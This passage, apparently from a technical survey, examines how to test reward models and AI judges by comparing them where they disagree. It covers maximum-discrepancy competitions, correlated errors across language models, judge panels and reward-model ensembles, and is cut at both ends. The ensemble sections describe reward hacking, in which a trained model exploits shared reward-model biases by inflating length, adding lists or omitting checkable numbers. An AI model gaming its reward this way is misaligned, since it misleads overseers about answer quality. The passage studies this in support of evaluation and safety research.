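In the compiler experiments, by contrast, the Csmith researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. The form of the output explains part of the difference. Each of the 241 results in the anti-missile program is either true or false, so two versions that get the same result wrong must give the same wrong answer. A Csmith program prints a checksum with many possible values, so two compilers with unrelated bugs would hardly ever make it print the same wrong one.

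Another difference is that all 27 students had to solve the same geometry problems, whereas each compiler team works largely on its own intermediate representation. Compilers may therefore be closer to Littlewood and Miller's case, in which different methods make different inputs hard.

The evidence for compilers is also weaker, because the Csmith researchers had no gold program. Even with an oracle, testers who see no joint failures can wrongly conclude that versions fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with joint failures once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, even though they would be more than 300 times as frequent as if the versions failed independently.

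## Setting reward models against each other where they disagree most

Reward models are easy to compare because each can score any answer to any prompt. But two of them may disagree on thousands of preference pairs, and an adjudicator can examine only a few. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) send the adjudicator the pairs on which two models' preferences differ most, then rank the models by how often the adjudicator sides with each. This is the most direct use of differential testing on reward models so far.

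### A method from the study of vision

The idea comes from research on human perception. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, wanted to compare models that predict how people see images. Even thousands of test images cover only a tiny fraction of possible images, so they had a computer construct the images that would best distinguish two models.

The computer holds one model's output fixed and alters an image until the other model's output is as high as possible, then as low as possible. The first model gives the two resulting images the same score, but the second gives them very different scores. If people easily see a difference, the first model is wrong. The test then repeats with the roles reversed.

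Their simplest example compares two models of the contrast between a bright square and a darker background. One predicts contrast from the difference in brightness, and the other from that difference divided by the background's brightness. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100. A square of 30 on a background of 10 and a square of 100 on a background of 80 both have a difference of 20, so the difference model predicts equal contrast, but their ratios are 2 and 0.25. If the first square stands out more, the difference model is wrong. A square of 20 on 10 and a square of 100 on 50 test the ratio model, because both have a ratio of 1 but their differences are 10 and 50.

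Wang and Simoncelli also compared two measures of image quality. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the pixels of a distorted image and the original, while the structural similarity index compares local patterns of brightness. Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 pairs of constructed images. At medium and high distortion, they could easily choose the better of two images with the same mean squared error, but they often disagreed about images with the same structural similarity. The structural similarity index therefore matched their judgments better, although it also failed on some images. The researchers cautioned that such a test can prove a model wrong but not right, and recommended using it alongside ordinary tests.

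Later versions select test cases from a large pool instead of constructing them. *Group MAD Competition* (Ma et al.) compared 16 measures of image quality using pairs selected from 94,880 distorted images. *I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared 11 programs that name the object in a photograph. For each pair of programs, Wang and colleagues selected the 30 photographs, from 168,000 unlabelled ones, on which the two answers differed most in meaning. Five graduate students checked the resulting 1,650 cases. Exactly one program was right in 53.5% of them, both were wrong in 13.6%, and both were right in 32.9%, usually because the photograph showed two objects. Wang and colleagues linked their method to McKeeman's differential testing and warned that it "cannot give an absolute performance measure".

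### Choosing the largest discrepancy

For reward models, each test case is a preference pair with answers a1 and a2. The margin s(a1) − s(a2) measures how strongly a model prefers the first answer, and it is negative if the model prefers the second. To compare reward models A and B, Luo and colleagues choose the preference pair that maximises

D = |[sA(a1) − sA(a2)] − [sB(a1) − sB(a2)]|

where each s is a score on a scale from 0 to 1. They then take the pair with the next largest D, and so on until they have as many as they want. These four preference pairs, with invented scores, show how the rule works:

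| Preference pair | A's scores for a1, a2 | B's scores for a1, a2 | A's margin | B's margin | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmings | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | +0.50 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Tax | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.50 | +0.85 | +0.02 | 0.83 |
| Chess | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.48, 0.50 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Tides | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.85, 0.15 | +0.70 | +0.70 | 0.00 |

The models choose different winners on lemmings and chess. The rule ranks lemmings higher because neither model has much of a preference on chess. The models agree completely on tides, so D is zero, and the adjudicator will never see the error if they are both wrong.

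Tax has the largest D, although both models prefer a1, A strongly and B only slightly. An adjudicator's verdict cannot separate the models here, because they are either both right or both wrong. Luo and colleagues' algorithm gives neither model a point in such a case, so the judgement is wasted. A tester could avoid this by first discarding every pair on which the models choose the same winner.

That filter is unnecessary when D exceeds 1, because no margin can be larger than 1 and so two margins with the same sign cannot differ by more than 1. But the five cases that Luo and colleagues publish in detail have discrepancies of only about 0.60 to 0.83. The formula alone did not guarantee that the two models would choose different winners in these cases, although the models' scores show that they did in all five.

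### Putting the scores on one scale

Reward models use different scales, so Luo and colleagues first convert each model's scores with

s′ = (s − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores that the model gave to any answer in the dataset.

Suppose B's raw scores run from 0 to 5 and B gives the two lemming answers 2 and 3. These become 0.40 and 0.60. Adding 10 to all of B's scores or multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change these values, because the minimum and maximum change in the same way. Without the conversion, adding 10 would still have no effect, because the rule, like the Bradley-Terry formula, uses only differences between scores. But multiplying by 100 would change B's margin from −1 to −100, and B's preferences would then almost entirely determine which cases the rule selects.

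A weakness of the conversion is that it depends on a model's highest and lowest scores. If B scores a single garbled answer at −20, its range grows from 5 to 25. B's converted lemming scores become 0.88 and 0.92, its margin shrinks from −0.20 to −0.04, and D falls from 0.70 to 0.54. The pair may now drop out of the selection even though B's raw scores for it are unchanged.

The conversion also discards information about confidence. For reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, a raw margin of 1 means a predicted 73% probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a raw margin of 10 means near certainty. If one model's scores span 5 points and another's span 50, a margin of 1 from the first and a margin of 10 from the second both become 0.20. A tester could compare the models' probabilities instead, if each model's probabilities are reasonably accurate.

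Another option is to compare only ranks, as Malik and colleagues did when they studied how reward models rate answers from eight language models. Ranks stay the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores, but they do not distinguish a strong preference from a slight one. The study found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model, or from closely related models, higher than other reward models do. Two reward models may therefore disagree about two equally good answers because of which models wrote them.

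### Ten reward models and 450 cases

Luo and colleagues collected prompts from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, programming, common misconceptions, everyday situations and open-ended requests. They had a language model rewrite the prompts to be more varied and complex, because the originals might have been in the reward models' training data. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated five answers with models drawn at random from a pool of 20. Each set of five answers formed ten preference pairs, which gave them 10,000 pairs to choose from.

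Ten reward models form 45 match-ups. For each match-up, the researchers selected the ten preference pairs on which the two models disagreed most, which made 450 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, then picked the better answer in each case. A reward model won a point if it had chosen the same answer as Claude and its opponent had not. The researchers turned the points into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, which can also rank chess players from the results of their games.

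The table compares the results with scores on *RewardBench 2*, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. ArmoRM's benchmark score comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the three models marked V2.

| Reward model | Agreement with Claude | *RewardBench 2* score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 76.7 |
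| Mistral-7B-unified | 65.3% | – |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 73.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 48.3% | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 78.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 36.7% | – |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 84.1 |

The model with the highest benchmark score came last. Across the eight models with both figures, the rank correlation is about −0.3, which is not clearly different from zero for so few models. In the photograph experiment, the competition's ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with ordinary test accuracy.

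The ranking changed little when Luo and colleagues repeated the competition five times with different prompts and answers. Most models kept their position or moved by one. Using only five cases per match-up gave nearly the same order as using 100. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to the particular prompts they drew, but the ranking would also be stable if the adjudicator consistently preferred certain kinds of answers.

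Luo and colleagues take the reordering as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well some reward models perform on unfamiliar prompts. They also suggest that larger models perform better, since the two 27-billion-parameter models came first. Size does not explain the order at the bottom of the table, where the DeBERTa model, by far the smallest of the ten, beat two of the V2 models.

### Why agreement averages 50%

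The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, and they would average about 50% however good or bad the reward models were. When two reward models choose different winners, Claude must agree with exactly one of them, so every case adds one success and one failure to the table.

An agreement rate of 24.9% therefore does not mean that a model is wrong about three quarters of preference pairs. The rate also depends on the model's opponents. Without the three V2 models, the other seven would still have averaged 50%, and most of their rates would have been lower than in the table.

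Very different error rates can produce the same result. Suppose A misranks 2% of all preference pairs, B misranks 4%, and both are wrong on 1%. A alone is wrong on 1% and B alone on 3%, so A wins three quarters of their disagreements. Now suppose A misranks 30%, B misranks 50%, and both are wrong on 20%. A alone is wrong on 10% and B alone on 30%, so A again wins three quarters. The competition cannot distinguish two good reward models from two poor ones, because it leaves out the pairs on which both are right or both are wrong.

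Both models could make many of the same errors here, since five of the ten competitors come from one developer, Skywork. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original *RewardBench* shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

The selected cases are also unusual, because each match-up uses only the ten most extreme of 10,000 preference pairs. A model that is rarely wrong, but very confident when it is, could lose most of these cases to a model that makes many small mistakes. Such cases may be useful to a developer looking for serious failures, but they don't reliably show which reward model makes fewer errors in normal use.

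Luo and colleagues say their method saves 95.5% of the labelling, because Claude judges 450 preference pairs instead of all 10,000. But judging all 10,000 would also give each model's error rate. A fairer comparison is with 450 pairs picked at random. Each verdict could then be used to score all ten reward models, and all 450 would give every model's rate of disagreement with Claude to within about five percentage points. The researchers tried random selection, and the ranking varied much more between runs. But they drew ten pairs separately for each match-up, and the two models would have agreed on many of them, leaving few disputes to count.

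### What the adjudicator likes

All of these rates are based on taking Claude's choice as correct. To check Claude's choices, Luo and colleagues had two other language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus, judge 200 of the selected cases. Each pair of the three models agreed on 94.5% to 96% of these cases. Three researchers in natural language processing also judged the 200 cases, and their majority verdict matched Claude's in 94.5% of them, GLM's in 93% and Gemini's in 92.5%.

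These figures are high for cases on which reward models disagree so sharply, and they make it unlikely that the ranking reflects a quirk of Claude's. But the losing answers may have been worse only as a matter of taste. Three people from one profession may have similar tastes, and a majority verdict doesn't show how often they disagreed.

The five published cases suggest that taste mattered a lot. A V2 model is on the losing side in all five, and Luo and colleagues conclude from three of them that some reward models prefer short answers even when a question needs a longer one. But they don't point to a false statement in any of the losing answers.

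One prompt asks what will happen if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth and that a 1958 Disney film staged it. The winning answer also explains how the film-makers did it and how lemming populations rise and fall. The researchers call the losing answer "factually correct" but superficial, and describe the V2 model that chose it as biased towards brevity. A reader who wanted a quick answer might also have chosen it.

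Another prompt is a request for a funny and inspiring poem for Women's Day. Claude chose a loose, modern poem that ends two of its first four lines with "attitude", while the V2 model chose one in regular rhyming couplets. Neither choice seems to be an error.

The researchers list a case about calming an aggressive cat as evidence that the V2 model is biased against comprehensive answers, but the model preferred the answer they label "Comprehensive Analysis". Both answers choose the same option from a list, and Claude preferred the other one, which had clearer formatting.

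Claude's instructions list accuracy, relevance, clarity, conciseness, depth, logic and practicality as criteria, but don't rank them. Conciseness and depth often conflict, so Claude had to decide which mattered more. It also had to pick a winner every time, so one reward model lost a point even when the two answers were equally good. In the photograph experiment, by contrast, people could record that both programs were right, and they did so in about a third of cases.

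Other evidence also counts against a simple bias towards short answers. RM-Bench is a benchmark of right and wrong answers written in different styles. On its easy questions the right answer has the more elaborate style, and on its hard questions the wrong answer does. According to Liu and colleagues, the V2 model that came last in the competition is right on 97.0% of the easy questions and 86.5% of the hard ones. If it generally preferred plain, short answers, it should do better on the hard questions than on the easy ones. ArmoRM, which finished in the middle, is right on 55.8% of the hard questions. Version 0.2 of the winning Skywork-Gemma model manages only 42.1%, which is worse than guessing. (The competition's entry has no version number.)

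This suggests that the winning reward model may have ranked first because it and the adjudicator both favor detailed, well-formatted answers. The V2 models may have lost partly because they favor such answers less. Counting how often Claude chose the longer answer in all 450 cases would be a simple first check.

The V2 models may still be making errors, however. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognise the right answer, whereas many of the competition's cases may involve two acceptable ones. A model could do well on RM-Bench and still favour the shorter of two acceptable answers. If people in general prefer the answers that Claude chose, as the three researchers mostly did, a reward model meant to predict human preferences has failed to predict them. That is an error if the developer wants the model to reward what people like, but not if the developer wants it to reward only what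 is correct.

### Retraining on the disputed cases

Luo and colleagues also used disputed cases as training data. They trained a reward model based on ArmoRM, then trained it further on 4,500 preference pairs that the competition selected and Claude labelled. The table gives its scores on *RewardBench 2* before and after this further training.

| Category | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
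| Factuality | 53.4 | 54.5 | +1.1 |
| Precise instructions | 36.6 | 38.1 | +1.5 |
| Mathematics | 51.6 | 56.1 | +4.5 |
| Safety | 78.0 | 76.4 | −1.6 |
| Staying on topic | 64.2 | 58.8 | −5.4 |
| Several right answers | 57.0 | 64.1 | +7.1 |

The paper reports an overall gain of 3.1 points after retraining, from 56.8 to 59.9. But the benchmark's overall score is the plain average of its six category scores, which average 58.0 after retraining, so the gain would be only 1.2 points.

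The categories also differ in size. The gain in mathematics is about eight of 183 prompts, while the loss in staying on topic is about 27 of 495. Luo and colleagues attribute the losses to the training set's small size and narrow coverage, which is possible. They did not train a second model on 4,500 randomly chosen pairs with Claude's labels, so the gains may come from Claude's labels in general rather than from choosing pairs on which reward models disagree.

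## Errors that several models share

Comparing two reward models does not reveal an error when both rank the wrong answer in a preference pair first. The number of errors missed this way depends on how accurate the two models are and how often they are wrong on the same pairs. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured both accuracy and shared mistakes in 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged the same claims from five datasets covering simple factual statements, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension, inferences from one sentence to another, and the tone of film reviews.

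### How often two judges accept the same false claim

Consider only the false claims, and let p₁ and p₂ be the fractions of them that the two judges accept. Let E₁ be 1 when the first judge accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second judge. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both accept the claim, so its average is the rate of joint acceptance, which Gorbett and colleagues call false agreement (FA). The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

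Cov(E₁, E₂) = FA − p₁p₂

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate that independent errors would produce. The second is the excess over that rate, which in Eckhardt and Lee's model comes from some inputs being harder than others.

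FA can't be larger than the smaller of the two error rates. Coverage is the share of the more accurate judge's errors that the other judge exposes by disagreeing:

C = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂)

Suppose the judges accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and ρ is 0.3. The two square roots are 0.3 and 0.218, so the second term is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or 0.0196. Adding 0.1 × 0.05 gives an FA of 0.0246, or about 2.5%, so coverage is 1 − 0.0246/0.05, or 51%. If the errors were independent, coverage would be 90%. The table shows what would happen on 10,000 false claims.

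| Correlation | Both accept | Only the better judge accepts | Only the weaker judge accepts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 450 | 950 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 246 | 254 | 754 | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0% |

In the last row, the judges still disagree on 500 claims, but the weaker judge is wrong on all of them. A comparison can therefore keep producing disagreements without finding any of the better judge's errors.

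If both judges have the same error rate p, the coverage formula simplifies to (1 − p)(1 − ρ). For accurate judges this is close to 1 − ρ. The same algebra applies to reward models that misrank preference pairs, as long as each pair has a right answer.

Gorbett and colleagues obtained each model's verdict in two ways. They used the probability that the model gave to the answer "Yes" when asked if a claim was true, and they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. With the two kinds of probe they tried, coverage averaged 39% and 43%, so the second judge missed more than half of the better judge's errors. When the researchers set both methods to accept the same number of claims, probes reduced false agreement, from 13.3% to 9.1% with one kind, because they were more accurate. The probes' errors were still at least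 as correlated as those from the first method.

### Using contradictions to find shared errors

Measuring FA normally requires labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to compute a lower bound without them. They pair each claim with its opposite. For example, one claim is that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and the other is that it is larger. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two judges each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is the lower bound on FA. The method is a metamorphic test of two judges at once, because reversing the comparison should reverse the verdict.

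In the researchers' example, two judges assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim. The lower bound is therefore 6%, while FA is 10%.

The bound misses errors that both judges make consistently. Suppose both accept that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and reject that it is smaller. Two correct judges would also accept one claim and reject the other, so a tester who doesn't know which claim is true can't distinguish the two cases. Gorbett and colleagues prove that more unlabelled verdicts can't raise the bound unless the tester assumes something about which claims are true.

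The bound accounts for more of the judges' false agreement when they contradict themselves more often. The models' text answers leaned heavily towards "Yes", and the bound accounted for between 71% and 98% of their false agreement, depending on the dataset. When the researchers corrected for the lean, the share fell to between 30% and 78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the share was only 5% to 39% on the three harder datasets they used for this test. Training a judge to be consistent thus makes its remaining errors harder to find this way. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can never rank A above B and also B above A, so the bound would always be zero for such models.

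### Choosing a different kind of judge

Gorbett and colleagues found that taking the second judge from a different model family, as a precaution against shared errors, made errors less correlated but did not consistently reduce false agreement. For one kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. For the other kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

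Part of the reason is that two of the five families contained only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed pairs and made those pairs look worse. Without them, mixed pairs had one point less false agreement on the first kind of probe and no less on the second.

The formula also predicts a modest effect. For two judges that each accept 20% of false claims, which is close to the study's average, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce FA from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 17% while leaving ρ at 0.36 would reduce FA slightly more. FA varied much more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%, so it is better to measure a pair's independence than to infer it from the developers' names.

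A judge with a different design may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary AI judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. They selected the 84 most confident errors that a decision model called Jev made on seven sets of human-rated essays, dialogues and other answers. Three AI judges then assessed the same items, and 96.0% of their 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

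Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges might also have interpreted the rating criteria the same way, while the raters followed conventions that weren't in the written criteria. In either case, the judges' verdicts would match each other and differ from the label.

### More capable models make more similar mistakes

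In the largest study of this kind, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. In a second dataset, from a leaderboard with 349 models and usually more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected from random errors.

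Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

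Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two judges that each choose the better of two answers 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs if their errors were independent (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91% instead, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For two equally accurate judges with only two possible verdicts, κ equals ρ. The full version of κ also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. By this measure, too, mistakes grew more similar as models became more capable.

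Two strong judges can share fewer errors than two weak ones even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose the error rate of both judges falls from 20% to 5% while the correlation between their errors, ρ, rises from 0.3 to 0.6 (invented values). Joint errors fall from 8.8% to 3.1%, but coverage, the share of a judge's errors that comparing the two exposes, also falls, from 56% to 38%.

AI judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key, and found this effect even after controlling for accuracy. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues found that a judge that uses its own answers as the key overrates weaker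 models, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own.

### Panels of judges

Correlated errors also limit what a larger panel can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

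n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The nine judges in Kohli's panel are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. With the same average correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

Kohli repeated the test on other tasks, including preference pairs from *RewardBench*. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and also took the majority answer. The table compares each panel's accuracy with that of its best member.

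| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *RewardBench* preference pairs | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because a developer needs labels to know which model is best. In the law test, the vote was about ten points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15. A panel with few effective votes can also beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data in online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations had only about 2.6 effective votes but outperformed every configuration in it.

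When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively contain the knowledge needed to answer the questions. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

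*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that the question format affects how often all models fail on the same question. On one set of difficult science questions, every model got almost none of the same questions wrong when they were multiple-choice, but all the models failed on some when they had to write their own answers. On open-ended tasks, correlations between pairs of models also underestimated how often all of them failed together, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. A tester who compares more than two judges should therefore count joint failures directly.

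### Why scores alone cannot reveal a common error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general result: judges' scores alone cannot reveal a mistake that the judges consistently share. Suppose three judges give an answer 8, 8 and 7. Its true quality may be about 8, or it may be 5, with all three overrating it by two or three points because it is neatly formatted. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish them.

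In the simplest case, each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all judges share and a part u of its own, and these parts are independent. For J judges,

Variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Here disagreement means the variance of the judges' scores around their own average. It depends only on u, the error specific to each judge, and adding judges reduces only that part of the error. If the shared error c has a variance of 0.4 and u has a variance of 0.6, the error variance of the average score falls from 1 with one judge to 0.52 with five and 0.406 with a hundred. It never falls below 0.4, and that limit can't be estimated from the disagreement.

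Finding the error that models share requires evidence from outside the group, such as a person's judgement or a program that checks the answer. Using another AI judge as the reference is risky, because if it underrates an answer by two points, every other judge seems to overrate it by two, which looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two references can solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. They tried two reference models from different families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For open-ended answers, the choice of reference could therefore change which judge appears to be wrong.

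### Ensembles of reward models

In a close counterpart to N-version programming, RLHF developers train several reward models on the same preferences and combine their scores, hoping that at least one model will give a bad answer a low score. This is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the language model learns to exploit a reward model's errors instead of writing better answers.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They tried combining the scores by taking the average and by two more cautious rules, which were taking the lowest score and subtracting a penalty proportional to the variance from the average. Suppose four models give an answer 8 and the fifth gives it 2. The average is 6.8, the lowest score is 2, and the average minus half the variance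 is 3.9. If all five mistakenly give it 8, the variance is zero and all three rules return 8.

When the reward models picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the cautious rules prevented reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, they reduced it, and eliminated it when combined with a small penalty for moving too far from the original language model. But Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of people, both to label the training data and to measure true quality. If that model also gave higher scores to needlessly long answers, for example, those answers would appear as an improvement in the results.

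Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more about answers from a language model trained using one of them. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked best. When they were used to choose the best of several summaries, the chosen summaries beat the original language model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model judged these comparisons.

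Even the best ensembles shared some errors. When the reward was for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%. When it was for quality, summaries doubled in length. When it was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

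Shared errors are more dangerous in training than in testing. Csmith generated its programs without regard to what any compiler would get wrong, whereas RLHF keeps adjusting the language model towards answers that score well. If every reward model overrates the same kind of bad answer, training will tend to make the language model produce it.

Later work supports Eisenstein and colleagues. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, training on it approaches the result of training on the true reward if the members have no bias in common. If they do, it approaches the result of training on their shared bias. In an experiment on school mathematics, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several evaluator models instead of an answer key. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the evaluators' scores kept rising. Afrin and Shihab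 found a modest benefit from combining reward models to choose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Five models together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, and no other weighting clearly beat a plain average.

Some developers discard training examples on which the judges disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested such a filter, warns that this filtering may remove cases where one judge correctly detected a safety problem that the others missed. Differential testing would instead send those cases to an adjudicator.

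### What disagreement still finds

A majority vote is wrong whenever most of the judges are wrong, but comparing their answers can expose the error if even one judge disagrees. In the Colombian law test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. Comparing the models would have missed errors on at most those five, but an adjudicator would have had to answer the other 205 questions, on which they disagreed, or two thirds of the test.

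Kohli's panel shows the same trade-off. On the first task in the table, the judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. On the other 681 items, the majority was wrong 251 times. Disagreement therefore flagged 90% of the panel's errors, but only 37% of the flagged items were errors, compared with 28% of all items. A dispute among so many judges on such contested questions is weak evidence of an error.

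Two fairly accurate judges can be a better choice. In the earlier example, the judges have error rates of 10% and 5%, with a correlation of 0.3, and they disagree on 1,008 of the 10,000 preference pairs. An adjudicator who checks these 1,008 pairs will find 754 of the weaker judge's errors and 254 of the better judge's 500 errors. Checking 1,008 random pairs would find about 50 of the better judge's errors.

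Disagreement between models also helps find errors in practice. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project to translate software in which a wrong translation had passed its tests. The developers noticed the error only when they tried a second model to save money and got a different result. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that how unlikely an answer is under a second model predicts errors better than the first model's own uncertainty does. Checking a model against itself is a poor substitute for checking it against another model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers by asking models the same questions 50 times and found that they often repeated the same wrong answer.

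A tester can also estimate how many errors the comparison misses. This requires checking some of the pairs on which the judges agree, because the disputed pairs show only how often each judge is wrong alone. In the example, the judges agree on 8,992 pairs and are wrong on 246 of them. A random sample of 1,000 agreed pairs would contain about 27 errors, give or take ten. The tester would then estimate coverage at between 43% and 62%, provided that the adjudicator does not make the same mistakes as the judges.

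To find more shared errors, the tester can start with cases where the judges agreed but at least one was unsure. Gorbett and colleagues used this approach to rank claims that both judges had accepted. Of the most doubtful tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% overall. Errors that both judges make confidently come last in such a ranking, and these may be common. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the AI judges were most likely to repeat Jev's errors where Jev was most confident.

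## Rewriting answers to see whether a reward model's score moves

In a metamorphic test, the tester rewrites a prompt or an answer without changing which answer is better. If the reward model's ranking flips, one of its two rankings must be wrong, so the test can find errors without a second reward model. Terragni points out that a metamorphic relation has to be written only once and can then check any number of automatically generated tests.

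### Deleting code that never runs

This kind of test has worked very well on compilers. Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), ran C programs on chosen inputs, recorded which statements ran, and deleted some of those that did not. On the same inputs, the shortened program must produce the same output as the original, although it may behave differently on others. The researchers call two such programs equivalent modulo inputs. For programs P and Q and a set of inputs I, this means

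P(i) = Q(i) for every input i in I

If a compiler turns P and Q into code that gives different outputs for one of these inputs, it has miscompiled P, Q, or both.

The deleted statements do not run in the test, but they still affect the compiler's output, because the compiler has to produce code that is correct for every input. One program from GCC's test suite contains a function with ten checks, each of which aborts the program if a value is wrong. All the values are right, so the program never aborts, and every compiler the researchers tried handled it correctly. Their tool, Orion, then removed the abort command from five of the checks, which made the function short enough for Clang to copy it into the place where it was called. According to LLVM's developers, one optimisation then combined three one-byte values into a single four-byte read. The next optimisation treated that read as undefined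 behaviour, because it went past the end of the data, and left out instructions that the program needed.

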